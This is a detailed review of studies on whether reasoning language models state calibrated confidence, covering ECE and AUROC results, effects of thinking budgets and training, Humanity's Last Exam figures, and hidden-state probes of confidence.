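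Finally, Yoon and colleagues gave three chat models three examples of R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning to imitate. Every calibration metric improved on both datasets, most of all for GLM-4, whose ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029. The baseline, however, was a two-turn prompt, and GLM-4's ECE was only 0.084 with the ordinary prompt of the main experiment. Compared with the ordinary prompt, the examples still helped in most cases, but Qwen2.5-Instruct's AUROC on NonambigQA fell from 0.720 to 0.696. The experiment also didn't test three examples of plain reasoning, so part of the benefit may come from having any examples to copy.

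### A question set with known probabilities

ECE compares confidence with outcomes that are either right or wrong, so it can't show what the correct confidence would have been on a single question. Michael and colleagues built a question set, LifeEval, where it can be calculated. A typical question gives the sex of an American and an age that the person has already reached, and asks for a guess at the age of death along with the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. If the guess is $k$ and the allowed error is $r$, official life tables give the true probability:

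$$p(k, r \mid a, s) = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i(a,s)\, q_i(s)$$

Here $a$ is the age already reached and $s$ the sex. $S_i$ is the probability of surviving from age $a$ to age $i$, and $q_i$ is the probability of dying at age $i$ for someone who reaches that age.

On LifeEval, mean expected calibration error was 0.037 for the five reasoning models and 0.150 for the six chat models, all from 2024 and 2025. Stated confidence correlated with the true probability at 0.94 on average for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models. Both groups guessed about equally well, with a mean probability of being right of 54.2% for the reasoning models and 52.8% for the chat models, compared with 56.8% for the best possible guesses. They differed in stated confidence, which averaged 53.5% for the reasoning models and 66.5% for the chat models.

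Much of it came from how the models' confidence responded to difficulty. Across all eleven models, confidence averaged 34.2% when the guess had to be within one year, although the true probability was 9.6%. When the guess could be off by up to 20 years, confidence was too low, averaging 80.5% when the true probability was 92.0%. Michael and colleagues measured this response by regressing overconfidence on difficulty. A coefficient near 0 means that confidence falls in step with the chance of being right, and a coefficient near 1 means that it hardly changes. The average was 0.168 for the reasoning models and 0.732 for the chat models, and Claude Haiku 3 reached 0.996. *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) found a similar contrast on tasks with several correct solutions. After long reasoning, confidence fell as the tasks became more complex. After short reasoning, it stayed high even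 though the models found a smaller share of the solutions.

The study can't isolate whether the trace explains the gap on LifeEval, because the two groups consist of different models and the prompts asked the chat models for step-by-step reasoning too. The grouping, which follows how companies market their models, is also doubtful. On logic puzzles from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, DeepSeek-R1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were right at least 95% of the time. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4, which count as reasoning models, scored 42% and 45%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, which counts as a chat model, scored 97%. This suggests that the two Claude models answered without long reasoning and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered with it. If the models are regrouped by these scores, the gap on LifeEval gets smaller but doesn't close, with a mean ECE of 0.046 for the four high scorers and 0.129 for the other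 seven models.

Those four models also have the advantage of drawing on the life tables more often. Michael and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to check the written reasoning for specific values from the tables. It found strong evidence of them in 71% to 72% of the responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 50% from o3 and 35% from Gemini 2.5 Flash, but in no more than 10% from any other model. A model that has memorised the tables can calculate the probability without any insight into its own reliability. When responses with any sign of the tables were excluded, mean ECE was 0.044 for the reasoning models and 0.133 for the chat models, but this left only 35 to 45 questions each for DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3.

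The two Claude Sonnet models may be the most informative. They probably wrote no long trace, and almost none of their responses contained strong evidence of the tables, although about a third of Claude Sonnet 4's contained weak evidence. Yet their ECEs of 0.040 and 0.063 were lower than that of any chat model, the lowest of which was GPT-4o's 0.085. Some of the gap between the groups therefore probably reflects better models in general.

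The other five question sets show a smaller gap, apart from the logic puzzles. These are averages of the models' ECEs:

| Question set | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| LifeEval | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| LSAT logic puzzles | 0.186 | 0.395 |
| HaluEval (judging a supplied answer) | 0.154 | 0.202 |
| BoolQ (true or false) | 0.100 | 0.123 |
| SAT reading questions | 0.140 | 0.155 |
| SciQ (science questions) | 0.064 | 0.067 |

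On the logic puzzles, the reasoning models were also far more accurate (75% against 45%), which accounts for a large part of their lower ECE. Stating lower confidence improves calibration only if a model was overconfident. On the SAT reading questions, one of the easier sets, o3 was right 98% of the time but stated an average confidence of only 76%, which gave it an ECE of 0.22, the highest of any reasoning model on that set.

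### Distillation and reinforcement learning

The effect on stated confidence depends on how developers train the reasoning model. In *Thinking Out Loud*, Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025) compared three training stages: an ordinary chat model, a model distilled by fine-tuning on traces from a stronger reasoning model, and a distilled model trained further with reinforcement learning. At 32 billion parameters, these were Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and Skywork-OR1-32B-Preview (which Yoon and colleagues call OR1-Preview). Each model stated its confidence as a percentage.

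| Benchmark | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (mathematics contest) | 10% → 66% → 51% | 0.752 → 0.240 → 0.183 | 0.695 → 0.813 → 0.928 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 39% → 63% → 64% | 0.411 → 0.217 → 0.174 | 0.603 → 0.798 → 0.790 |
| SuperGPQA | 31% → 48% → 50% | 0.446 → 0.352 → 0.298 | 0.644 → 0.659 → 0.665 |
| LiveBench, reasoning part | 43% → 73% → 85% | 0.472 → 0.152 → 0.074 | 0.556 → 0.777 → 0.876 |
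| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 5% → 7% → 7% | 0.623 → 0.702 → 0.624 | 0.615 → 0.611 → 0.615 |
| FreshQA (current facts) | 35% → 36% → 36% | 0.438 → 0.483 → 0.442 | 0.732 → 0.769 → 0.789 |

On the four reasoning benchmarks, ECE fell at both stages. Zeng and colleagues conclude that both kinds of training improve calibration, but the fall after distillation comes mainly from higher accuracy. On AIME, the chat model was right 10% of the time and had an ECE of 0.752, so its mean confidence was about 0.85. If the distilled model had still stated 0.85, its ECE would have been about 0.19, lower than its actual 0.240. Distillation did improve the ranking, at least on three of the four benchmarks.

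The evidence for a change in confidence itself is stronger for reinforcement learning. Skywork was less accurate than the distilled model on AIME but still had a lower ECE, so its confidence must have fallen considerably. On GPQA and SuperGPQA, ECE fell by about 0.05 while accuracy rose by only one or two percentage points. Zeng and colleagues also found better calibration after reinforcement learning at 14 billion parameters. Their model, DeepCoder, was trained on programming problems but was slightly better calibrated than its distilled predecessor on science questions too.

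Relative to a random ranking, confidence was much better at picking out errors on AIME after distillation, as the distilled model's AUROC also indicates. Zeng and colleagues report that distillation made errors harder to separate by confidence, because a precision-recall score for errors fell from 0.959 to 0.753. But a random ranking's expected score on this measure equals the share of answers that are wrong, and that share fell from 0.90 to 0.34.

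Calibration did not improve on the two factual benchmarks. Distillation raised ECE on both, and reinforcement learning then brought it back to about its original level. At 14 billion parameters, distillation also raised ECE, but reinforcement learning reversed much less of the increase. DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, was however better calibrated than the chat model DeepSeek-V3 on both benchmarks, with an ECE of 0.324 against 0.515 on SimpleQA. Yoon and colleagues likewise found that the advantage of reasoning models grew with size.

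Part of the reason is that the reasoning models rarely declined to answer. Across the two factual benchmarks, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct did not attempt an answer in 2,492 responses, compared with 76 for the distilled model and 63 for Skywork. Zeng and colleagues calculated ECE only over attempted questions, so the chat model could leave out many of the questions it knew least about. The distilled model answered these too, and got 3.7% of them right. ECE also rose on the questions that both models attempted, from 0.591 to 0.640, so the difference in declined questions doesn't explain the whole increase.

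Reasoning does not always have this effect on refusals. Zeng and colleagues cite an earlier OpenAI test in which o1 declined more questions than GPT-4o and was better calibrated. *TRAPSBench* (2026), which asks unanswerable questions about videos, found that thinking made one model abstain 4 to 13 percentage points more often when it should, and made another abstain less often. How developers train the reasoning probably matters more than whether a model reasons.

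R1-Distill-Qwen-32B is better calibrated than Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on Yoon and colleagues' factual questions but worse on those of Zeng and colleagues. One likely cause is difficulty, since both models are right about half the time on NonambigQA but less than 10% of the time on SimpleQA. A model that rarely states confidence below 55% can't be well calibrated on SimpleQA. Another likely cause is the response format. Zeng and colleagues asked for a percentage, and when Yoon and colleagues asked for a number without bins, the distilled model's advantage in ECE on NonambigQA also disappeared. Zeng and colleagues also tried asking for confidence in a second turn, but this did not help the distilled model on SimpleQA, where its ECE was 0.725, against 0.506 for the chat model.

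### Frontier models on Humanity's Last Exam

For more recent models, the best public source of calibration figures is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. Its leaderboard gives a calibration error based on the model's stated confidence. The formula squares the gap in each bin before averaging, so large gaps count for more than they do in ECE:

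$$\sqrt{\sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,(\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m)^2}$$

where $n_m$ is the number of answers in bin $m$ and $n$ the total. An encyclopedia article, *Humanity's Last Exam*, lists Scale's figures from 18 February 2026 by model. The last column gives the error that a model of the same accuracy would have if it claimed to be certain of every answer.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always certain |
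|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Thinking) | 34.4% | 46 | 66 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49 | 68 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 | 76 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7% | 83 | 94 |

Llama 4 Maverick, a chat model, had by far the highest error, but most of the difference came from accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was only slightly better calibrated than a model that is always certain, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Pro did much better.

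Calibration has improved at the top of Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard, though less than accuracy has. In August 2025, the leading model had an accuracy of 25.3% and a calibration error of 50. On the current Scale Labs page, updated 17 September 2026, the leader has an accuracy of 54.8% and an error of 39. If that model always stated 100% confidence, its error would be 45. Nine of the top ten models have published calibration errors, which range from 20 to 57.

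The models in second and third place have almost the same accuracy, 46.5% and 46.4%, but calibration errors of 20 and 51. The second-place model's mean confidence can't be above 67%, because calibration error is never smaller than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy. The third-place model's stated confidence is close to 100% on everything. Two frontier models can therefore be equally accurate but differ greatly in how reliable their stated confidence is.

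These errors are probably larger than the same models would show on ordinary questions. The organisers accepted a question only if several leading models of the time had failed it, which favours questions that models answer confidently but wrongly. Some of the official answers may also be wrong. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that this was the case for about 30% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions. When the official answer is wrong, a model that is confident and correct counts as overconfident.

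## Does thinking longer keep improving stated confidence?

Writing a trace usually improves a model's stated confidence, but a longer trace isn't necessarily better than a shorter one. Some researchers report that stated confidence keeps improving as a model thinks longer, and others that the model becomes overconfident. Their studies make different comparisons:

- a trace against no trace, on the same questions
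- a larger thinking budget against a smaller one, on the same questions
- long traces against short traces, on different questions

Comparing traces across different questions can be misleading. Suppose a model answers a set of easy questions and a set of hard ones, first with a small thinking budget and then with a large one.

| Questions and budget | Tokens in trace | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence |
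|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, small budget | 300 | 94% | 92% | 2 points |
| Easy, large budget | 500 | 95% | 95% | 0 points |
| Hard, small budget | 4,000 | 85% | 45% | 40 points |
| Hard, large budget | 12,000 | 75% | 50% | 25 points |

The large budget makes the model less overconfident on both sets. Within the large-budget runs, the model is overconfident by 25 points in the long traces and not at all in the short ones. This gap arises only because the model writes long traces for hard questions, but someone who saw only these runs might blame the extra thinking.

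### Forcing a model to think for longer

Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, varied the thinking budget on the same questions. They gave R1-Distill-Qwen-32B 270 questions, about half factual and half mathematical, with any answer options removed. They cut off traces that reached the budget, and if the model tried to finish early, they added the word "Wait" to make it continue. The model then gave an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%.

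With 100 to 500 tokens of thinking, accuracy rose from about 40% to 63%, and AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.80. Mean confidence stayed at about 95% for right answers and fell to about 80% for wrong ones.

The model also solved more problems, so its remaining mistakes may have been of a different kind. The factual questions largely avoid this problem. The table compares responses with no reasoning trace to responses under a budget that brought the average length to about 220 tokens.

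| Questions | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| All | 39% → 55% | 0.56 → 0.72 |
| Factual | 51% → 53% | 0.66 → 0.84 |
| Mathematical | 27% → 56% | 0.59 → 0.73 |

On the factual questions, AUROC rose by 0.18, although accuracy hardly changed. The size of the gain is uncertain because there were only about 135 questions, but the gain is too large to be explained by chance.

Without a trace, the model's confidence was a somewhat better guide within each group than across all questions (0.56). This is probably because the model didn't lower its confidence on mathematics, where it was right much less often than on facts.

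Gains shrank as traces got longer. AUROC rose by 0.16 over roughly the first 220 tokens and by another 0.13 over the next 3,200, reaching 0.851. The model was still badly overconfident even when its confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones well. If it was right 63% of the time and its confidence was 95% in right answers and 80% in wrong ones, its mean confidence was about 89%, which is 26 points too high.

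The prompt included an instruction to keep re-evaluating confidence while reasoning, which users' prompts normally lack. This may account for some of the improvement, but it is probably not the main cause, since Yoon and colleagues removed an explicit confidence assessment from the same model's traces and saw little harm.

Yoon and colleagues also tried forcing extra thought, with less success. After reasoning models finished their traces, they added "Wait," and had the models continue for further rounds. This didn't reliably improve the Brier score on NonambigQA. But when they cut natural traces short, calibration improved as they kept more of the trace. They suggest that the quality of the thinking matters more than the quantity. Both results would make sense if models usually stop after considering the alternatives they can think of, and telling them to wait rarely produces new ones.

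Podolak and Verma, by contrast, found that confidence on factual questions kept improving as they added tokens, even though such questions normally need little thought. The difference in scoring may matter, because AUROC could improve while the Brier score stayed the same if extra thinking led the model to rank correct answers above wrong ones more often but also raised its confidence in the wrong ones. The two teams also used different prompts, and Yoon and colleagues asked for one of ten confidence bins instead of any percentage the model chose.

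### Does the model have an estimate before it thinks?

Podolak and Verma draw a bolder conclusion from their results. They argue that the model has no internal estimate of its own reliability that it can simply report, so it must first write out possible answers and then summarise how much they varied. They base this on their finding that stated confidence was barely informative without a reasoning trace.

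Podolak and Verma also tested whether the trace contains everything that goes into the stated confidence. GPT-4o-mini read R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's 3,400-token traces, listed the candidate answers and predicted which one R1-Distill-Qwen-32B would give. The entropy of that prediction, used as a measure of doubt, separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.841, almost as well as R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's own stated confidence (0.851).

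This is good evidence that a trace contains useful signs of doubt, but it doesn't show which of the two accounts is right. A model with an internal estimate could write its doubts into the trace, where any reader would find them. Although the two scores had similar AUROCs, their rank correlation was only 0.57, so they often ranked answers differently. The reader may also have used its own knowledge, because it was prompted to include the correct answer among the candidates even when the trace hadn't mentioned it.

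Podolak and Verma's own figures count against the claim that there is nothing to report. Without a trace, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.66 on factual questions, close to what Yoon and colleagues found for the same model. This is weak but better than guessing. More importantly, a score based on agreement among ten short answers, also without a trace, reached 0.88 over all the questions. The probabilities from which the model draws its answers therefore already contain a good deal of information about its reliability. The model seems to lack a way to turn that information into a number when it answers at once. Podolak and Verma come close to saying this when, discussing future work, they mention uncertainty "already latent in these models".

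Studies of hidden states support the same conclusion. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on the hidden states of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, taken after the model had read a question and before it had written anything. Probes trained on trivia questions also predicted whether the models would answer other sets of knowledge questions correctly, and did so better than the models' own stated predictions. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.881 for predicting whether a program the model was about to write would pass its tests, compared with 0.657 using prompt length alone.

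*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) comes closest to directly contradicting the claim. Probes on an event-forecasting model detected a well-calibrated confidence signal from the last token of the prompt onwards, but the model's stated probabilities were overconfident. Its forecast was also largely fixed before it began to reason. This suggests that the overconfidence comes more from how the model reports its estimate than from the estimate itself.

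Evidence also suggests that models use such internal signals when they state their confidence as a number. According to *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), a model forms a representation of its confidence before it reaches the request for a rating, stores it, and retrieves it when it writes the number. That representation contains information beyond the token probabilities.

The internal estimate may still be a poor guide to correctness. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, hidden states of Gemma 3 27B just before the answer explained 39% of the variance in its stated confidence, but predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59. A probe that reads the model before it answers may also mostly detect hard questions. Even if the model had a perfect sense of difficulty from the start, a trace could still add information about whether a particular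 answer is right.

The safer conclusion is that R1-Distill-Qwen-32B reports its uncertainty poorly unless it thinks first.

### Higher effort settings

Users of commercial models can often choose how much effort the model spends on thinking, though they usually can't force a trace to continue. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini on five question sets. On the harder sets, the models often stated more than 85% confidence in wrong answers. Across the five sets, Gemini's expected calibration error (ECE) rose as its accuracy fell, with a correlation of almost exactly −1. We would expect this if Gemini stated about the same confidence regardless of difficulty. Claude's correlation was weaker, at −0.69.

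Mei and colleagues also tested only two of the models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Averaged over all the questions, deeper reasoning made the models more accurate and better calibrated, contrary to the paper's headline claim that it makes models more overconfident.

The harm appeared on particular questions. These are the changes from low to high effort, averaged over the two models:

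| Question set | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | up 10.8 points | down 5.5 points |
| StrategyQA (implicit multi-step questions) | little change | little change |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | up slightly | up by much more |

Average confidence seems to have risen even on GPQA. If the models were overconfident throughout, a 5.5-point fall in ECE and a 10.8-point rise in accuracy mean that it rose by about 5.3 points. The accuracy gain justified this increase, unlike the one on SimpleQA, where the extra thinking produced few new right answers.

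Mei and colleagues then looked only at questions that a model got wrong at every effort level. High effort raised ECE on these questions by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude. Because every answer was wrong, ECE here equals the mean stated confidence, so the models became more confident in their wrong answers.

That is a real problem, but the way the questions were selected may make it look worse than it is. The selection excludes every question on which more thinking led to a right answer, and confidence may have risen more on those. If so, stated confidence would have become better at separating right answers from wrong ones, even though it also rose on the wrong ones. Mei and colleagues don't report AUROC, which measures this separation, so we can't tell whether it improved.

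They also gave a fresh copy of the model the first copy's trace and answer, and had it state a new confidence without changing the answer. Asking it neutrally to assess the trace slightly raised average ECE, while asking it to find flaws lowered average ECE, especially on SimpleQA.

The effect varied between models. A second look helped o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more overconfident, and the share of its stated confidences between 90% and 95% nearly doubled. Claude had been the best calibrated on average, so it had less to gain from being more cautious, but that doesn't explain why its confidence rose.

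The improvement for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 may not mean that they found the actual mistakes. Asking a model to find flaws can lower its confidence in every answer, which reduces the ECE of an overconfident model even if it criticises right and wrong answers equally. OpenAI also doesn't release o3-mini's original trace. Mei and colleagues asked models with hidden traces to include their reasoning in the response, so the second copy of o3-mini probably reviewed an account written for the user.

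### Judging how confident experts are

The strongest claim that longer thinking harms calibration comes from Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*. They took 300 statements from Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reports, in which scientists rate their confidence in many findings as "low", "medium", "high" or "very high". They hid the rating and asked the model to guess it.

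In this test, "overconfidence" means guessing that the experts were surer than they were. The model never says how likely its own answer is to be right. It could often overestimate the experts' certainty and still be well calibrated about its own answers, provided it gave those answers low confidence. The experiment measures how well a model judges the strength of scientific evidence, which the other studies don't measure.

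Lacombe and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash thinking budgets from 0 to 24,576 tokens. Accuracy was 41.7% without thinking, peaked at 45.0% with budgets of 64 to 192 tokens, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens, and returned to 41.7% at the largest budget. At its peak, the model got only ten more labels right out of 300 than it did without thinking, which could easily be chance. The drop from the peak to the low point was 28 labels, which is less likely to be chance.

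Overconfidence rose from 6% without thinking to 21.3% with 384 tokens of thinking. The pattern was similar on a second set, in which the model guessed how the World Health Organization's cancer agency had rated the evidence that various substances and other exposures cause cancer. Overconfidence there rose from 15.6% to 35.6% at 320 tokens, and accuracy fell from 66.9% to 62.4% as soon as the model began to think.

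Lacombe and colleagues conclude that overconfidence worsens with longer thinking. But both increases they give figures for occur below 400 tokens, which is short for a reasoning model. The results are therefore better evidence that brief thinking can increase overconfidence on this task than that very long thinking does.

### Long traces on hard questions

Zeng and colleagues sorted answers to the science questions of GPQA Diamond and SuperGPQA by trace length, without changing the thinking budget. Longer traces went with lower accuracy and lower stated confidence, so the models adjusted in the right direction. Up to 10,000 tokens, accuracy and confidence fell at a similar rate and ECE showed no clear trend. Beyond that, ECE rose modestly for the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models. DeepSeek-R1's confidence fell more sharply on long traces, and its ECE stayed low.

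As in the invented example, the rise past 10,000 tokens may come from the questions that need such long traces. A model that works for that long is probably working on a problem it can't solve, and might have been just as overconfident if stopped at 5,000 tokens. To settle this, researchers would need to cut the traces for the same questions at different points, as Yoon and colleagues did with factual questions.

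Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, argue that a single model's calibration error on the same questions first falls and then rises as the reasoning budget grows. But on their 47 questions, Llama-3.1-8B's expected calibration error (ECE) went from 0.044 to 0.104, 0.050 and 0.015, which doesn't follow that curve. These values are also impossibly small, because ECE can't be less than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, which they report as at least 0.25.

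### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the studies' use of different measures. Podolak and Verma found a large improvement in ranking, but wrong answers still had about 80% confidence. Mei and colleagues found that many wrong answers had confidence above 85% and treated this as a failure. Both descriptions could fit a single model that ranks its answers well but states too high a confidence overall.

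The studies also start from different amounts of reasoning. Podolak and Verma found the steepest gains between no trace and a few hundred tokens. The lowest setting that Mei and colleagues tested already includes some thinking, so their comparison may miss most of the benefit. Lacombe and colleagues also began at zero but saw overconfidence rise straight away, so the starting point can't explain their climate results. The different task is the more likely reason.

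Missing knowledge probably explains much of what remains. A model can often solve a mathematical problem by working longer, but it can't work out an obscure date that it never learned, so further thought can only go over the same guesses. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) describes a case in which gpt-oss-20b, at low effort, considered a few possibilities and declined to answer. At higher effort, it went from "maybe in 2005" to being fairly sure of 2005, which was wrong. The paper also reports that longer traces repeat false answers more often. The model may treat each repetition as further support, although it adds no evidence.

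This is only part of the explanation, because thinking can also reveal that the model lacks the relevant knowledge. In Podolak and Verma's tests on factual questions, longer traces produced almost no new right answers but made the wrong ones easier to pick out. A model that tries to recall a fact and finds several candidates has a reason for doubt, which it can report. Whether the search ends in doubt or false certainty seems to depend on the model, as the difference between o3-mini and Claude suggests.

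Overconfidence can fall when thinking turns up something new. *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* found that on tasks with several correct solutions, more rounds of reflection led models to find more of the solutions, and their overconfidence fell significantly.

Extra effort can also make a model's estimates more cautious without making them better calibrated. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), models estimated quantities such as health statistics and gave ranges that should have contained the true value 95% of the time. The ranges contained it only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and effort level. Higher effort produced wider ranges, but the share that contained the true value didn't change significantly.

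In the climate test, search helped far more than longer thinking. With a search tool, Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy rose from 45.0% at its best thinking budget to 88.3%, and its average error towards higher confidence fell from 0.265 to 0.097 on a scale from 0 to 3. Some of that gain may come from finding the answers themselves, since the climate reports are online with their labels. But even without search, a small classifier that Lacombe and colleagues trained on other labelled statements from the same reports scored 53.7%, compared with 48.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best reasoning model without search.

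## Does stated confidence track correctness, and can training make it do so?

After a reasoning trace, a model's stated confidence usually ranks right answers above wrong ones more often than chance, but far from perfectly. In June 2026, Kumaran, of Google DeepMind, found that stated confidence was a better predictor of whether the model would later decide to give the answer to a user than of whether the answer was correct.

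### Confidence and the decision to commit

The experiment uses three separate calls to the model. In the first, the model reasons and answers a question. In the second, it sees the question, its answer and its reasoning trace, and picks one of ten confidence classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain". In the third, it sees the same material and either commits to the answer, which sends it to an imaginary user, or abstains, which replaces it with "I don't know". The second call doesn't mention abstention, so the model can't adjust its confidence to fit a choice it knows is coming.

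Kumaran tested Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 Thinking, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B in thinking mode. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, the hard part of SuperGPQA, Humanity's Last Exam, and a four-option version of SimpleQA. For each of the 16 combinations of model and question set, Kumaran measured how well stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, and how well it separated answers the model gave from those it withheld.

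Confidence predicted the decision better than correctness in 15 of the 16 combinations, with a median difference in AUROC of 0.16. In 13 of them the 95% confidence interval for the difference lay entirely above zero. The exception was Kimi K2 on Humanity's Last Exam, where nearly all its stated confidences were close to the top of the scale. These are the results for GPT-OSS-120B:

| Question set | Accuracy | AUROC, correctness | AUROC, decision | Abstained when right | Abstained when wrong |
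|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 63.7% | 0.67 | 0.75 | 17.6% | 29.8% |
| MMLU-Pro | 86.1% | 0.77 | 0.96 | 3.3% | 29.2% |
| SuperGPQA, hard | 56.5% | 0.67 | 0.84 | 11.5% | 31.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 7.0% | 0.59 | 0.83 | 38.9% | 46.8% |

All four models abstained more often on wrong answers than on right ones in every question set. But GPT-OSS-120B got 93% of its answers wrong on Humanity's Last Exam and committed to more than half of those wrong answers.

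Reasoning doesn't seem to create or remove this pattern. The median difference was 0.13 in four models that answered without reasoning, and Kumaran found no significant difference between these models and the ones that reasoned.

### Could an honest estimate produce the same gap?

Suppose that a model's stated confidence is a perfectly honest estimate and that the model abstains whenever it falls below 75%. On 100 invented questions, this might give:

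| Stated confidence | Right | Wrong | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45 | 5 | Commit |
| 60% | 30 | 20 | Abstain |

Confidence predicts the decision perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0, because the model bases the decision on its confidence. Its AUROC for correctness is only 0.70, because answers given with 60% confidence are right 60% of the time and those given with 90% confidence are still wrong 10% of the time. Even though this model's confidence is well calibrated, the difference of 0.30 is almost twice the median difference that Kumaran found.

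Kumaran acknowledges this problem and tries to settle it with a residual analysis on the models that answer at once. For these models, the answer-token probability was the best available predictor of correctness, with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80. Kumaran fitted a straight line to predict stated confidence from the temperature-scaled token probability and kept the residual, the part of stated confidence that the line didn't explain. Kumaran argues that if stated confidence is an honest estimate plus random noise, the residual should be mostly noise and predict neither correctness nor the decision.

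The part of stated confidence that token probability didn't explain predicted the decision, with a median AUROC of 0.64 across eight combinations of model and question set, but was almost no help in predicting correctness (0.49). The part of token probability that stated confidence didn't explain predicted correctness better (0.69).

So in these models, part of stated confidence varies with the model's decision and not with whether the answer is correct. Kumaran calls this part commit-readiness, the model's disposition to stand behind its answer, but the analysis also allows a plainer description.

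The noise might be in the model's estimate of whether its answer is correct, and not just in the number it writes. A model that overrates its chemistry answers would state high confidence in them and commit to them, whether or not they were right. Its confidence would still be an estimate of correctness, though a mistaken one.

Under either interpretation, once a model has stated high confidence, a user learns little more from seeing it stand by its answer.

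### The weaker test in reasoning models

For reasoning models, Kumaran could get token probabilities in only seven of the 16 combinations. On SimpleQA and MMLU-Pro, Kumaran cut the trace at 95% of its length, asked for the current answer, and read the probabilities of the options. On SuperGPQA, the models had often not settled on an answer by that point and the reading was close to chance (about 0.52), so Kumaran read the probabilities after the full trace. Humanity's Last Exam has no fixed options, so Kumaran used the log probability of the written answer.

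| Model and question set | Where Kumaran read the probability | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, SimpleQA | 95% of trace | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, MMLU-Pro | 95% of trace | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, SuperGPQA | End of trace | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Humanity's Last Exam | Written answer | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-235B, SimpleQA | 95% of trace | 0.54 | 0.56 |
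| Qwen3-235B, MMLU-Pro | 95% of trace | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-235B, SuperGPQA | End of trace | 0.64 | 0.56 |

Stated confidence was the better predictor of correctness in four of the seven cases. At 95% of the trace, the most likely option already had an average probability above 0.99 on SimpleQA and MMLU-Pro.

This makes the token probability a poor control for the residual analysis. Subtracting a score that is nearly constant, or nearly unrelated to correctness, removes little of the honest information in stated confidence. Kumaran also subtracted the effect of whether the answer was right, and the remainder kept a median of 87% of its power to predict the decision. But that control can't rule out an honest estimate either. In the invented example, the remainder would keep 100% of its power, because the model's confidence still varies among right answers and among wrong ones.

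Testing whether the remainder also predicts correctness would settle the question, but that comparison is reported only for the models without reasoning. The rival interpretation therefore remains possible for reasoning models.

Kumaran's evidence from hidden states also comes from models that weren't reasoning. In Gemma 4 31B with thinking switched off, a probe placed just after the answer predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, but correctness with only 0.66. Some gap is expected, because the model makes the decision itself, while correctness depends on facts it may not have. In a second experiment, Kumaran took the direction in the hidden states that separated high from low stated confidence, removed the part shared with token probability, and pushed the model towards the low end while it was deciding. The model then abstained more often, so the internal state linked to stated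 confidence can influence the decision.

### Does the wording match the model's internal confidence?

People also judge a model's confidence from how it writes. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026; listed for ICML) compared the wording of reasoning traces with the models' internal confidence.

Gemini 2.5 Flash read each step of a trace and gave it a decisiveness score $D$ from 0 (very hesitant) to 1 (fully assertive). The match between wording and internal confidence $C$ at step $s_i$ is

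$$F(s_i) = 1 - |D(s_i) - C(s_i)|$$

There is no agreed way to measure $C$, so Gani and colleagues used three:

- DeepConf's token score, divided by 8 and capped at 1
- a score that weights token probabilities using the hidden states and carries over some confidence from earlier steps
- the share of ten new continuations, all started from the same point in the trace, that are consistent with the step

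They then averaged the match across the range of internal confidence that each model actually uses. These are the averages over five question sets in mathematics, science, law and general reasoning:

| | DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49.9% | 58.5% |
| Decisiveness | 0.717 | 0.628 |
| Match with token score | 0.784 | 0.759 |
| Match with hidden-state score | 0.771 | 0.734 |
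| Match with continuations | 0.660 | 0.674 |

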